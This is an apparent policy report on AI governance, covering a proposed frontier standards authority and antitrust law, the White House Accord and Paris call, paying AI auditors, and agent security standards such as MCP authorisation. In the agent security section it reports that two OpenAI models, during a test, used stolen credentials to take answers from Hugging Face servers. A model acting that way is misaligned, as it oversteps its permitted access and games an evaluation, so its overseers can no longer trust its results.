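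But open developers cannot recall a dangerous model after people have copied it, which makes testing before release more valuable. Free testing would address the complaint about cost without exempting open developers. It would not bring in Chinese developers, whom an American authority has no obvious way to compel. If American customers can download an untested foreign model, the companies that wait for tests may be hurt by the delay without gaining much safety.

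Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI models run on, has challenged the case for acting urgently on AI safety. He said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science" and that making it was irresponsible. If he is right, a joint delay would postpone useful products to avoid a very unlikely disaster. Nvidia does, however, sell more chips when developers expand quickly. Huang's argument is stronger against slowing the whole industry than against tests for hacking or a common incident report, which would be worth having even if AI could not cause extinction.

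Meta has signed a voluntary agreement with the White House but not an international declaration that commits companies to common technical standards. This is consistent with a preference for controls that each company runs itself, but it is weak evidence of Meta's reasons because Google made the same choice while it was planning the authority.

Binding law is the best answer to free-riding, because a developer can't win customers by skipping a test that the law requires every developer to take. In June 2026 Amodei himself argued for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

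Law also allows the public to hold testers to account, although putting the government in charge does not guarantee this. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the administration to publish its plan for overseeing frontier models. It argues that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews these models.

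The weakness of this position is timing, because legislators might write today's immature tests into law or agree on nothing for years. The failed executive order suggests that even one branch of government is divided. As a compromise, AISI wants to develop good practice with companies, without mandating requirements, and then use the results to inform formal standards. That could produce good tests quickly, but companies could still skip them.

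### Agreeing on tests and agreeing on pace

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to compete less. US courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, almost automatically. They judge most technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A shared test of whether a model helps hackers would normally get the more lenient treatment, but an agreement not to release any new model before June looks much more like a restriction on output.

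A safety motive gives competitors limited protection from antitrust law. A society of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 because antitrust law does not accept the defense that competition itself is too dangerous. Agreements on how quickly to introduce technology can also harm safety. In 1969 US carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of jointly delaying pollution-control equipment.

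AI companies faced such a claim within a week of Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies on 18 September in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed, largely through public statements on 12 September, to slow down, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

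The plaintiffs object to an alleged private agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not oppose companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to prove that the agreement existed, and courts generally require more than evidence that competitors said or did similar things at about the same time. The suit does not show that the planned authority is illegal, because its claims are allegations from September and concern pace more than common tests. But even a weak suit is expensive, and company lawyers may respond by keeping engineers away from joint meetings.

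Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the US government issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin. Both could be right, since the companies probably need no exemption to agree on an incident format but would benefit from one before discussing release dates.

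Government supervision can help protect a self-regulatory body such as FINRA from antitrust claims, as two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963 the Court allowed a claim against the exchange for ordering its members to cut off an outside broker's telephone connections, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 it rejected a claim over the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC did supervise. By going ahead without the government, the founders therefore give up this legal protection as well as the power to enforce rules.

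Existing law offers some protection from antitrust claims. Under a 2004 law, a standards body that notifies the government and follows open, balanced procedures can limit its liability to actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount. The companies that take part do not get this protection. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, though private plaintiffs may still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements and gives participants an antitrust defence, but the administration would have to show that an agreement on AI testing fitted the Act's purposes.

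Under the legally safest design, the authority would publish its methods and results, and each developer would decide alone when to release its models. Customers and governments could then choose whether to buy an untested model. This avoids a joint decision about pace, but the authority gives up its most direct way of preventing free-riding. If it wanted members to promise to wait, it would be in a much stronger legal position with a statute that authorized this.

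### The White House Accord and the Paris call

On 29 September, days after the plan for the authority became public, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set some dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

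| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from using other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

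The Accord names the companies and gives them deadlines, which settles some questions that the authority has left open. It gets large competitors to take similar steps at about the same time, which should help them coordinate. Each of the six can hire an auditor without worrying that it alone will bear the expense.

The accord does not create a shared test or give anyone the power to stop a release. The minimum standards are internal, so the six companies could each write different ones, much as each AI company has decided what to put in its model cards. The companies are also due to hire auditors before the authority is likely to have certified any, and auditors' fees and state audit laws raise separate questions. A voluntary accord also cannot exempt its signatories from antitrust law, so it does not provide the waiver that Amodei requested.

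In November, another group of companies and governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Signatories also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, so the Paris call is closer to the authority's planned work than the Accord is. It is unclear how anybody would enforce these commitments.

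| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not named by BetaKit |
| SpaceX, owner of SpaceXAI | Signed | Not named by BetaKit |
| Cohere | Did not sign | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed |
| Governments | United States | Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands |

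BetaKit names only four of the ten companies that signed the Paris call, so Nvidia or SpaceX could be among the other six. The declaration is also still open to new signatures.

Cohere's signature supports Gomez's claim that he opposes the founders' control, not safety rules. Mistral, a French company known for its open models, also signed, which suggests that developers of open models will accept shared standards when they help write them. The founders could test this by offering both companies seats on the authority's board before the authority settles its methods.

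Google's position is the most surprising because it is helping to build a body that would test models before release but did not sign a declaration that supports independent testing. It may have objected to another part of the text or preferred an American arrangement. Only two of the body's three founders have therefore made the same promises through both the body and the declaration.

Governments may soon change AI developers' options again. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, including how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. Britain is aiming for a global agreement at the G20 summit in November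 2027, according to the Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

If the founders keep to their schedule, they will launch the authority at about the time the task force finishes. They could improve its chances by asking the task force for an antitrust exemption limited to safety testing and a rule that federal agencies buy only models that have passed the tests. The purchasing rule would give developers a reason to submit their models and, because the government would rely on the tests, give it a reason to check how the authority ran them.

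## Paying for audits and certificates of AI systems

Under the White House Accord, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Other AI firms already pay for audits because their business customers want evidence of an outside check. The value of that evidence depends on what the auditor examined and who chose the auditor.

### What the auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers a company's management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records it uses to control its work. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have certificates. A certificate may cover only part of a company, so buyers should check that it includes the product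 they want to buy.

A certified company can still sell a chatbot that gives wrong answers, because the auditor checks that the company has a process for finding and handling errors, not that each product is free of them.

Harmonised standards support particular European laws. Once the European Commission formally recognises one, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published the first such standard for the EU's AI Act in July 2026, but the Commission had not yet recognised it when CEPA described it. The standard covers how providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, organise and document their quality controls.

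Firms that follow the European standard will not always have to buy a certificate, because the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. Biometric systems and AI inside products such as medical devices may still need assessment by an outside body. The EU has also postponed some of the most demanding duties until 2027 and 2028, so firms have less reason to pay for an assessment now.

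An auditor can also check a developer's safety practices. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor to check their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass the audit.

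| | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standard | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How a company manages AI | Quality controls for high-risk systems | Whether a developer has a safety framework and follows it |
| Why a firm would pay | Customers ask for it | It helps to show compliance with the AI Act | State law requires it |
| What remains uncertain | How well each product works | Risks outside the Act's requirements | Whether the framework is strict enough |

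### From gap analysis to surveillance

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 follows the usual procedure for management systems:

1. The company decides which products and departments the certificate will cover.
2. Its staff or a consultant carry out a gap analysis, comparing current practice with the standard.
3. The company fills the gaps, for instance by naming someone to handle complaints about its AI.
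4. It audits itself, and senior managers review the results.
5. An outside auditor reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready.
6. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures.
7. The company corrects any serious failures, and the certification body decides whether to issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years.
8. The auditor returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carries out a fuller one before the certificate expires.

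Private bodies, not ISO, carry out these audits and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, and a national accreditation service can check that a body meets them. Britain's service accredited its first body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. An unaccredited body may charge less, but the buyer of a certified product then has less assurance about the audit.

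Certification bodies usually quote each client a separate price, because the length of an audit depends on the client's size and the scope of the certificate. The client also has to pay for its own staff's time, which can cost more than the auditor.

Suppose, for illustration, that preparation and audit together cost a vendor $50,000. A vendor with 20 customers would spend $2,500 per customer, while one with 2,000 would spend $25. The small vendor might still pay for the audit if one large customer refused to sign a contract without a certificate. The cost would be much harder to justify if each customer asked for a different certificate.

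### Paying several times for the same evidence

CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, which overlap but are not interchangeable. Both may require much of the same evidence, such as records of who approved a system and what tests it passed. Large companies can afford the duplicated work, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

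Assessors can reduce the duplication by sharing criteria, which lets them reuse one another's evidence and still issue separate certificates. Mutual recognition also reduces it, because one authority accepts another's certificate in place of its own.

Suppose a vendor needs three certificates at $50,000 each. Of each $50,000, $30,000 goes on gathering evidence that all three assessors want, and $20,000 on work specific to that certificate. With these invented numbers, sharing the evidence would save 40%:

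| | Total cost | Per customer, with 20 customers | Per customer, with 2,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate assessments | $150,000 | $7,500 | $75 |
| Three assessments with shared evidence | $90,000 | $4,500 | $45 |
| One certificate that everybody accepts | $50,000 | $2,500 | $25 |

Mutual recognition saves the most, but it makes sense only if the certificates cover nearly the same things. If one is easier to get than the others, firms will choose it, and the weakest requirements will in effect apply to everybody.

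### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to develop shared criteria for assessing AI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia plans to turn existing international standards into specifications that assessors can apply. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks, but two auditors may disagree about how thorough the assessment has to be. One layer of Appia's specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors check whether a firm has met them.

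The specifications are modular, so each firm would have an assessor examine only the parts relevant to its role. A model developer could show that its model met certain modules and pass the evidence on. A company that built a booking agent on that model would then pay only to have its own additions assessed.

A single assessment could save a lot of money when many firms use the same model. In an invented example, if 1,000 vendors would each spend $10,000 examining the model, they would spend $10 million in total. Replacing all of that work with one $500,000 assessment would save $9.5 million. The developer would pay for the assessment while the vendors saved money, so the developer would need to recover the $500,000 through its prices or extra sales.

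Reuse also has risks. An error in the shared assessment would affect all 1,000 vendors, whereas separate checks might have caught it. The evidence could become outdated when the developer changed the model, and it might not apply to a vendor that used the model in a way the assessor had not considered.

Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with large users of AI such as Mastercard and Siemens. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* cites the prospect of third-party checks and reusable evidence as a reason the company helped found Appia. Other members have a more direct interest in assessments. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI insures AI risks and expects shared criteria to help insurers price them.

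Their expertise is useful, but some of them would profit if customers demanded more assessments than they needed. Appia's launch announcement does not commit members to be assessed or to accept one another's evidence. Any savings therefore depend on whether auditors, customers and regulators later agree to rely on the shared evidence.

### Who pays the auditor

Sharing evidence can make audits cheaper, but it doesn't make auditors more honest. Each way of paying them creates a different conflict of interest:

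| Who pays | Conflict of interest | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm | A strict auditor may lose the client | The firm can look for a lenient auditor |
| A pool funded by a levy on the industry | The auditor may want to please whoever assigns the work | The largest payers may try to control the pool |
| Customers | The auditor may neglect harm to people who aren't customers | Each customer would prefer another to pay |
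| Insurers | The auditor may look only at losses the policy covers | Few insurers have enough data to price AI risks |
| The state | The auditor may avoid results that embarrass the government | The budget can change after an election |

The planned standards authority for frontier AI would certify auditors, which could exclude incompetent ones. But a competent auditor that depends on a client's fees still has a reason to be lenient. Frontier developers are few and large, so losing one as a client could cost a specialist audit firm much of its income.

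### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed fresh approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval if they filed false reports. Even so, they often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests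 that some auditors skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
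- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits that were checked against repeat readings falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. The new system reduced that rate by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The biggest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if an audit reported their pollution accurately.

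The experiment does not show that paying auditors from a pool would be enough by itself. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of each, although non-experimental evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. Without repeat readings, a pool might just have paid auditors more for the same false reports. The researchers also raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy.

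Pollution is easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two experts may disagree about whether a developer's precautions against misuse are adequate. A pool for AI audits could at least pay a second team to repeat some tests and re-examine some records without warning. Such checks would find falsified results more reliably than they would find poor judgement.

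Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This fits the worry that a large client gets a more lenient assessment, although the comparison isn't an experiment.

### What Illinois and California changed

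The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue, including that of affiliates, above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

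These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest but not the one in Gujarat. A developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, or keep a lenient one for as long as it likes. The rules also don't require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may be unable to judge whether the developer hid an embarrassing finding.

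DLA Piper reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty may matter less than the publicity, especially if business customers read the published reports.

California has begun to regulate auditors of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge market rates to the firms they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. The state cannot use the law to make a firm hire one.

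A companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register from 2029 if they check controls that a firm needs to comply with state law. A purely commercial ISO/IEC 42001 audit therefore appears to fall outside it. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. The final version dropped an earlier proposal to bar them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, so an auditor who hopes for a job later still has a reason to be lenient.

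Both states let developers reuse some evidence. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict and requires independent audits. California's agency must, where practicable, accept reports that firms prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. These provisions could save developers money if more governments require audits. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the verifiers large developers hire, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

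Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicts in MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Auditors may start preparing that year, but neither the Illinois audits nor California's registration rule will have begun.

### What a firm gains in law

Some laws reward firms for following a voluntary standard, though the benefits vary widely. Many refer to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, which has no official certificate. The table combines the California laws with examples from Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, which reviewed state laws and the bills before legislatures in early 2026.

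| Law or bill | What the firm does | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passes or at least undergoes an audit under a recognised standard | Can use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
| California AB 1405 | Uses a registered auditor when the law applies | None beyond a valid audit |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Publishes how it uses outside standards | Meets a duty to disclose |
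| Texas's AI law | Follows NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent | A possible defence against state enforcement |
| Washington HB 2157 (bill) | Follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | The law presumes that it complies |
| New York S 1169 (bill) | Follows NIST's framework or one the attorney general names | Meets a direct requirement |
| Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792 (bills) | Builds outside standards into its testing or risk management | Protection from some product-liability claims |

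The Texas defence applies when a firm finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially follows the framework, so a firm that bought a certificate but ignored the procedures would not qualify. Colorado's original AI law required firms that deploy AI to follow such a framework and offered a defence for doing so, but a state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.

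Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can consider it but may still find the firm liable. In an invented example, a vendor faces a 1% chance of losing a $5 million claim. An audit that gave it a complete defence would be worth up to $50,000, enough to pay for the audit in the earlier example. If the audit only reduced the chance of losing by a fifth, it would be worth $10,000. A vendor should therefore read the exact wording of the law before paying for an audit to gain legal protection.

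Fryc notes that courts already use industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, even where no AI law mentions them. But following a standard has not always protected companies from punitive damages, particularly when they knew about a remaining danger and did nothing. An audit could therefore harm a firm's defence. Under AB 1405, the auditor must describe the deficiencies it finds and, where appropriate, how to fix them. If the firm ignored a deficiency and somebody was hurt, the report could help the victim's lawyers.

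### Do certificates make AI safer?

Sceptics argue that certificates provide reassurance more than safety. The firm chooses what the certificate covers and who does the audit, and customers may want the document without caring how strict the audit was. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 on related grounds. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, but Appia was set up to address the same lack of agreed criteria.

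The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could build similar confidence in AI. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI auditors have few definitions as settled as accountants' detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt.

Preparing for an audit can improve safety even if the auditor is mediocre. For example, a company that names someone to handle incidents will probably respond faster when one happens. No study seems to have compared incidents at certified AI firms with those at similar uncertified ones, and such a comparison would be difficult because careful firms may be more likely to seek certificates.

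A certificate helps buyers choose between vendors only if careless firms find it hard to get one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a certificate brings in $100,000 of extra profit. A careful vendor can earn one for $50,000, while a careless vendor would have to spend $150,000 fixing its systems. Only the careful vendor will pay, so buyers can tell the two apart. If a lenient auditor will pass the careless vendor for $60,000, both will buy a certificate and it will no longer help buyers choose. Plants in Gujarat faced much the same choice when they could buy a favourable report for less than the cost of an honest one.

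Buyers can partly protect themselves by reading the certificate's scope and asking how often the certification body refuses, suspends or withdraws certificates. A low rate could mean that its clients prepare well, but a body that has never failed a client should have to explain why.

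## Agent security standards for tool vendors and cloud providers

An auditor has weeks to examine a firm, but a hotel's booking system has only seconds to decide whether to carry out an AI agent's request. Suppose again that a travel company's agent wants to cancel a hotel booking. A well-protected request would go through these steps:

1. The model picks the hotel's cancellation tool from a list and writes a request with the booking number.
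2. The developer's software, running on a cloud provider's machine, sends the request to the hotel through a connecting protocol.
3. The hotel's system asks for an access token, a temporary electronic pass, and gives the address of the identity service that issues them.
4. The identity service asks someone at the travel company to approve cancellations, then issues a token for that hotel and that purpose.
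5. The developer's software sends the request again with the token.
6. The hotel checks the token and cancels the booking.

Each firm has something to build if the request is to be authorised, limited, recorded and, if necessary, stopped:

| Firm | Authorise | Limit | Record | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Obtain a token for the right tool | Ask only for the permissions the task needs | Log what the model requested | Cancel the task |
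| Identity service | Confirm who is giving approval | Attach permissions and an expiry time | Log each approval | Withdraw the approval and tell the tool vendor |
| Cloud provider | Give credentials only to the right machine | Restrict which addresses the agent can reach | Store the logs | Shut the machine down |
| Tool vendor | Check every token | Refuse anything the token does not cover | Log what it did | Reject withdrawn tokens |

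Stopping an agent takes more cooperation than authorising it. If the hotel can check a token without contacting the identity service, a one-hour token may keep working for up to an hour after the travel company withdraws its approval. The hotel could check every token with the identity service, which would slow each request, or the identity service could notify the hotel of the withdrawal. The Shared Signals Framework is an open standard for such notices. An executive at Okta, which sells identity services, told SC Media that a warning from the security company CrowdStrike could lead Okta's customers to demand further proof of identity or log an account out.

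An agent can hold a valid token and still misbehave. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, two of its models had used stolen credentials to take answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A tool vendor may be unable to tell a stolen token from a legitimate one, but giving tokens short lifetimes and narrow permissions limits the damage a stolen one can do.

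### What MCP leaves optional

The most widely used protocol for connecting AI agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool vendor runs an MCP server, a program that describes the vendor's tools in a standard format and carries out requests. The agent's software contains an MCP client, which reads the descriptions and sends the requests.

The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorisation optional. Its rules for vendors that choose it build on OAuth, the framework that lets one app use an account on another without learning the password. The main rules for a server on the web are:

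- The server publishes the address of its identity service.
- The client names the server it wants to reach when it asks for a token.
- The client sends the token with every request.
- The server rejects any token issued for a different service, and never passes one on.
- If a token does not cover a request, the server should name the missing permission so that the client can ask for it.

Naming the server matters because an agent may use dozens of tools. Without that rule, a careless or dishonest weather service could use a token it had received to cancel hotel bookings.

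There are good reasons not to require authorisation everywhere. A public train timetable needs no login, and a tool on the user's own computer can take its credentials from that computer. Optional authorisation also makes MCP less work to adopt, because a vendor can connect its tools first and protect them later. But it also means that a hotel can truthfully advertise MCP support even if it lets any caller cancel any booking.

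The MCP specification tightens some rules in stages. When an identity service replies to a client, it can include its own name to help the client detect impostors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, the July 2026 revision requires clients to check the name whenever it is present. Identity services "should" send the name but don't yet have to, though a later version of the specification is expected to require it. Clients can prepare for that change while still working with older services, much as web servers prepared for congestion marking.

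MCP helps less with records. The protocol's July revision deprecates its logging feature, meaning developers should stop relying on it, according to an Agentic AI Foundation preview. That feature sent a tool's diagnostic messages to the client and was never a tamper-proof account of what an agent did. A vendor could follow every authorisation rule and still have no signed record to show in a dispute.

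### How many servers check who is calling

Two surveys from 2025 give a rough idea of how vendors used this freedom. In July, the security company Knostic searched the internet for MCP servers and found 1,862. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. If those 119 were a random sample, it is unlikely that more than about 3% of the 1,862 required a login to list their tools. Letting a stranger see a tool is less serious than letting them use it, though, and some of the servers may have been experiments or held nothing private.

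In October another security company, Astrix, reported on the code of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers. It found that 88% needed credentials, but 53% relied on fixed keys or similar long-lived secrets and only 8.5% used OAuth. These results are compatible with Knostic's because a server may need a key to reach the hotel's database and still not check who is sending it requests.

Both companies sell protection against such weaknesses, and both surveys predate the 2026 revision, so the current shares may be quite different. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. These counts cannot establish the current shares, because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly and a developer who installs one may leave authorisation switched off.

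Tool vendors can't assume that the businesses deploying agents have already checked them. Mondaq cites a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents went live with full security approval.

### Three hundred links or 56

The strongest commercial reason to adopt a common protocol is that it saves work. If six AI developers each write a link to each of 50 tool vendors, they need 6 × 50 = 300 links. With one protocol, each firm implements it once, for a total of 6 + 50 = 56 implementations. If every firm supports three rival protocols, the total rises to 3 × 56 = 168.

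The total also depends on which side supports the rivals:

| Arrangement | Developers' implementations | Vendors' implementations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One protocol | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Three protocols, and everyone supports all three | 18 | 150 | 168 |
| Three protocols, developers support all, each vendor picks one | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Three protocols, vendors support all, each developer picks one | 6 | 150 | 156 |

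Competing protocols therefore add fairly little integration work if the six developers support all of them, but much more if the 50 vendors have to. They can even leave a small vendor worse off than having no protocol at all. A hotel that deals with only two developers needs two separate links without a protocol, but would need three implementations if it had to support every protocol.

In online shopping, the work seems to fall on vendors. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* describes companies that want agents to use their services and are building support for at least two shopping protocols, as well as schemes for identifying agents and special payment tokens from the card networks.

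Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, while OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI narrowed the Agentic Commerce Protocol's scope from completing purchases inside ChatGPT to helping people find products. A shop that had built its system around ChatGPT's checkout would have lost some of the value of that work.

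Some new protocols work with others rather than competing with them. Google and Shopify's protocol can work through MCP or Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one company's agent hand a task to another's. Such connections previously needed custom code for every pair, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure all support A2A, but Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. OpenAI said on 1 December that it wanted its personal assistants to communicate with one another but was not actively working on it, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026).

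The count also leaves out maintenance. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had five versions in about 20 months. The Agentic AI Foundation expected the latest version to require only modest changes to servers that look things up, but a broader review of servers that keep track of long tasks. A hotel server that stores each guest's half-finished booking would need more rewriting than a weather server. Shared code reduces this work, and MCP developers run conformance tests on their official software libraries.

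### Overlapping groups in 2026

Several groups are writing standards for agents, and a tool vendor has to decide which deserve its engineers' time:

| Group | Who takes part | What it produces | Licence and dues | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | 305 organisations in October | MCP and other shared software | Open source and free to use; companies pay dues by tier | Heavy downloads of MCP kits |
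| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Anyone who answers its consultations | Voluntary guidelines | Free, with no membership | Consultations in early 2026 |
| FIDO Alliance's agent working groups | Chairs from CVS Health, Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa | Specifications for logins and payments by agents | Members pay dues; the code Google contributed is open source | Under development |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations in August | SAFE, a scheme for sharing reports of incidents | Draft open to public comment; dues not reported | Draft |
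| Blueprint Alliance | 13 founding members | A framework for managing agents' identities and access | Promises open, freely shared standards; dues not reported | Recently launched |

Membership is growing faster than results can be judged. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members in August, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, which is too little time for most of them to have changed any product.

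The groups' work overlaps less than their names suggest. NIST is studying which existing identity standards suit agents that work continuously and use several systems in turn. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE, which would give companies a confidential way to report incidents and near misses. The alliance would warn the parties affected and look for recurring failures. SAFE therefore responds after a control fails and does not check requests.

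Okta launched the Blueprint Alliance with companies such as Salesforce, ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The alliance plans to use existing protocols, including MCP and the Shared Signals Framework. It wants every agent to have its own identity, permissions limited to one task, and a way for it to be contained immediately.

Frontier developers have joined some of these groups but not others. SC Media found none in the Blueprint Alliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance by August. But Anthropic and OpenAI sponsor the Coalition for Secure AI, an older group with similar aims and more than 50 sponsors. A scheme for reporting agents' misbehaviour would be much less useful without the companies that train the models, since they hold much of the evidence.

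In November, rival AI companies were reportedly working together on more protocols for communication between agents (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). Tool vendors should wait for a specification and its licence before budgeting for these protocols.

Dues probably matter less than staff time. Vendors can use MCP without joining anything, so membership mainly gives them influence. If a vendor sent an engineer to five groups for one day a week each, that would take up a full-time job, perhaps $300,000 a year. The expense would be negligible for Google, but a firm with ten engineers would lose a tenth of its engineering capacity, so small vendors will mostly have to accept what larger ones decide.

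### Payments have the clearest route

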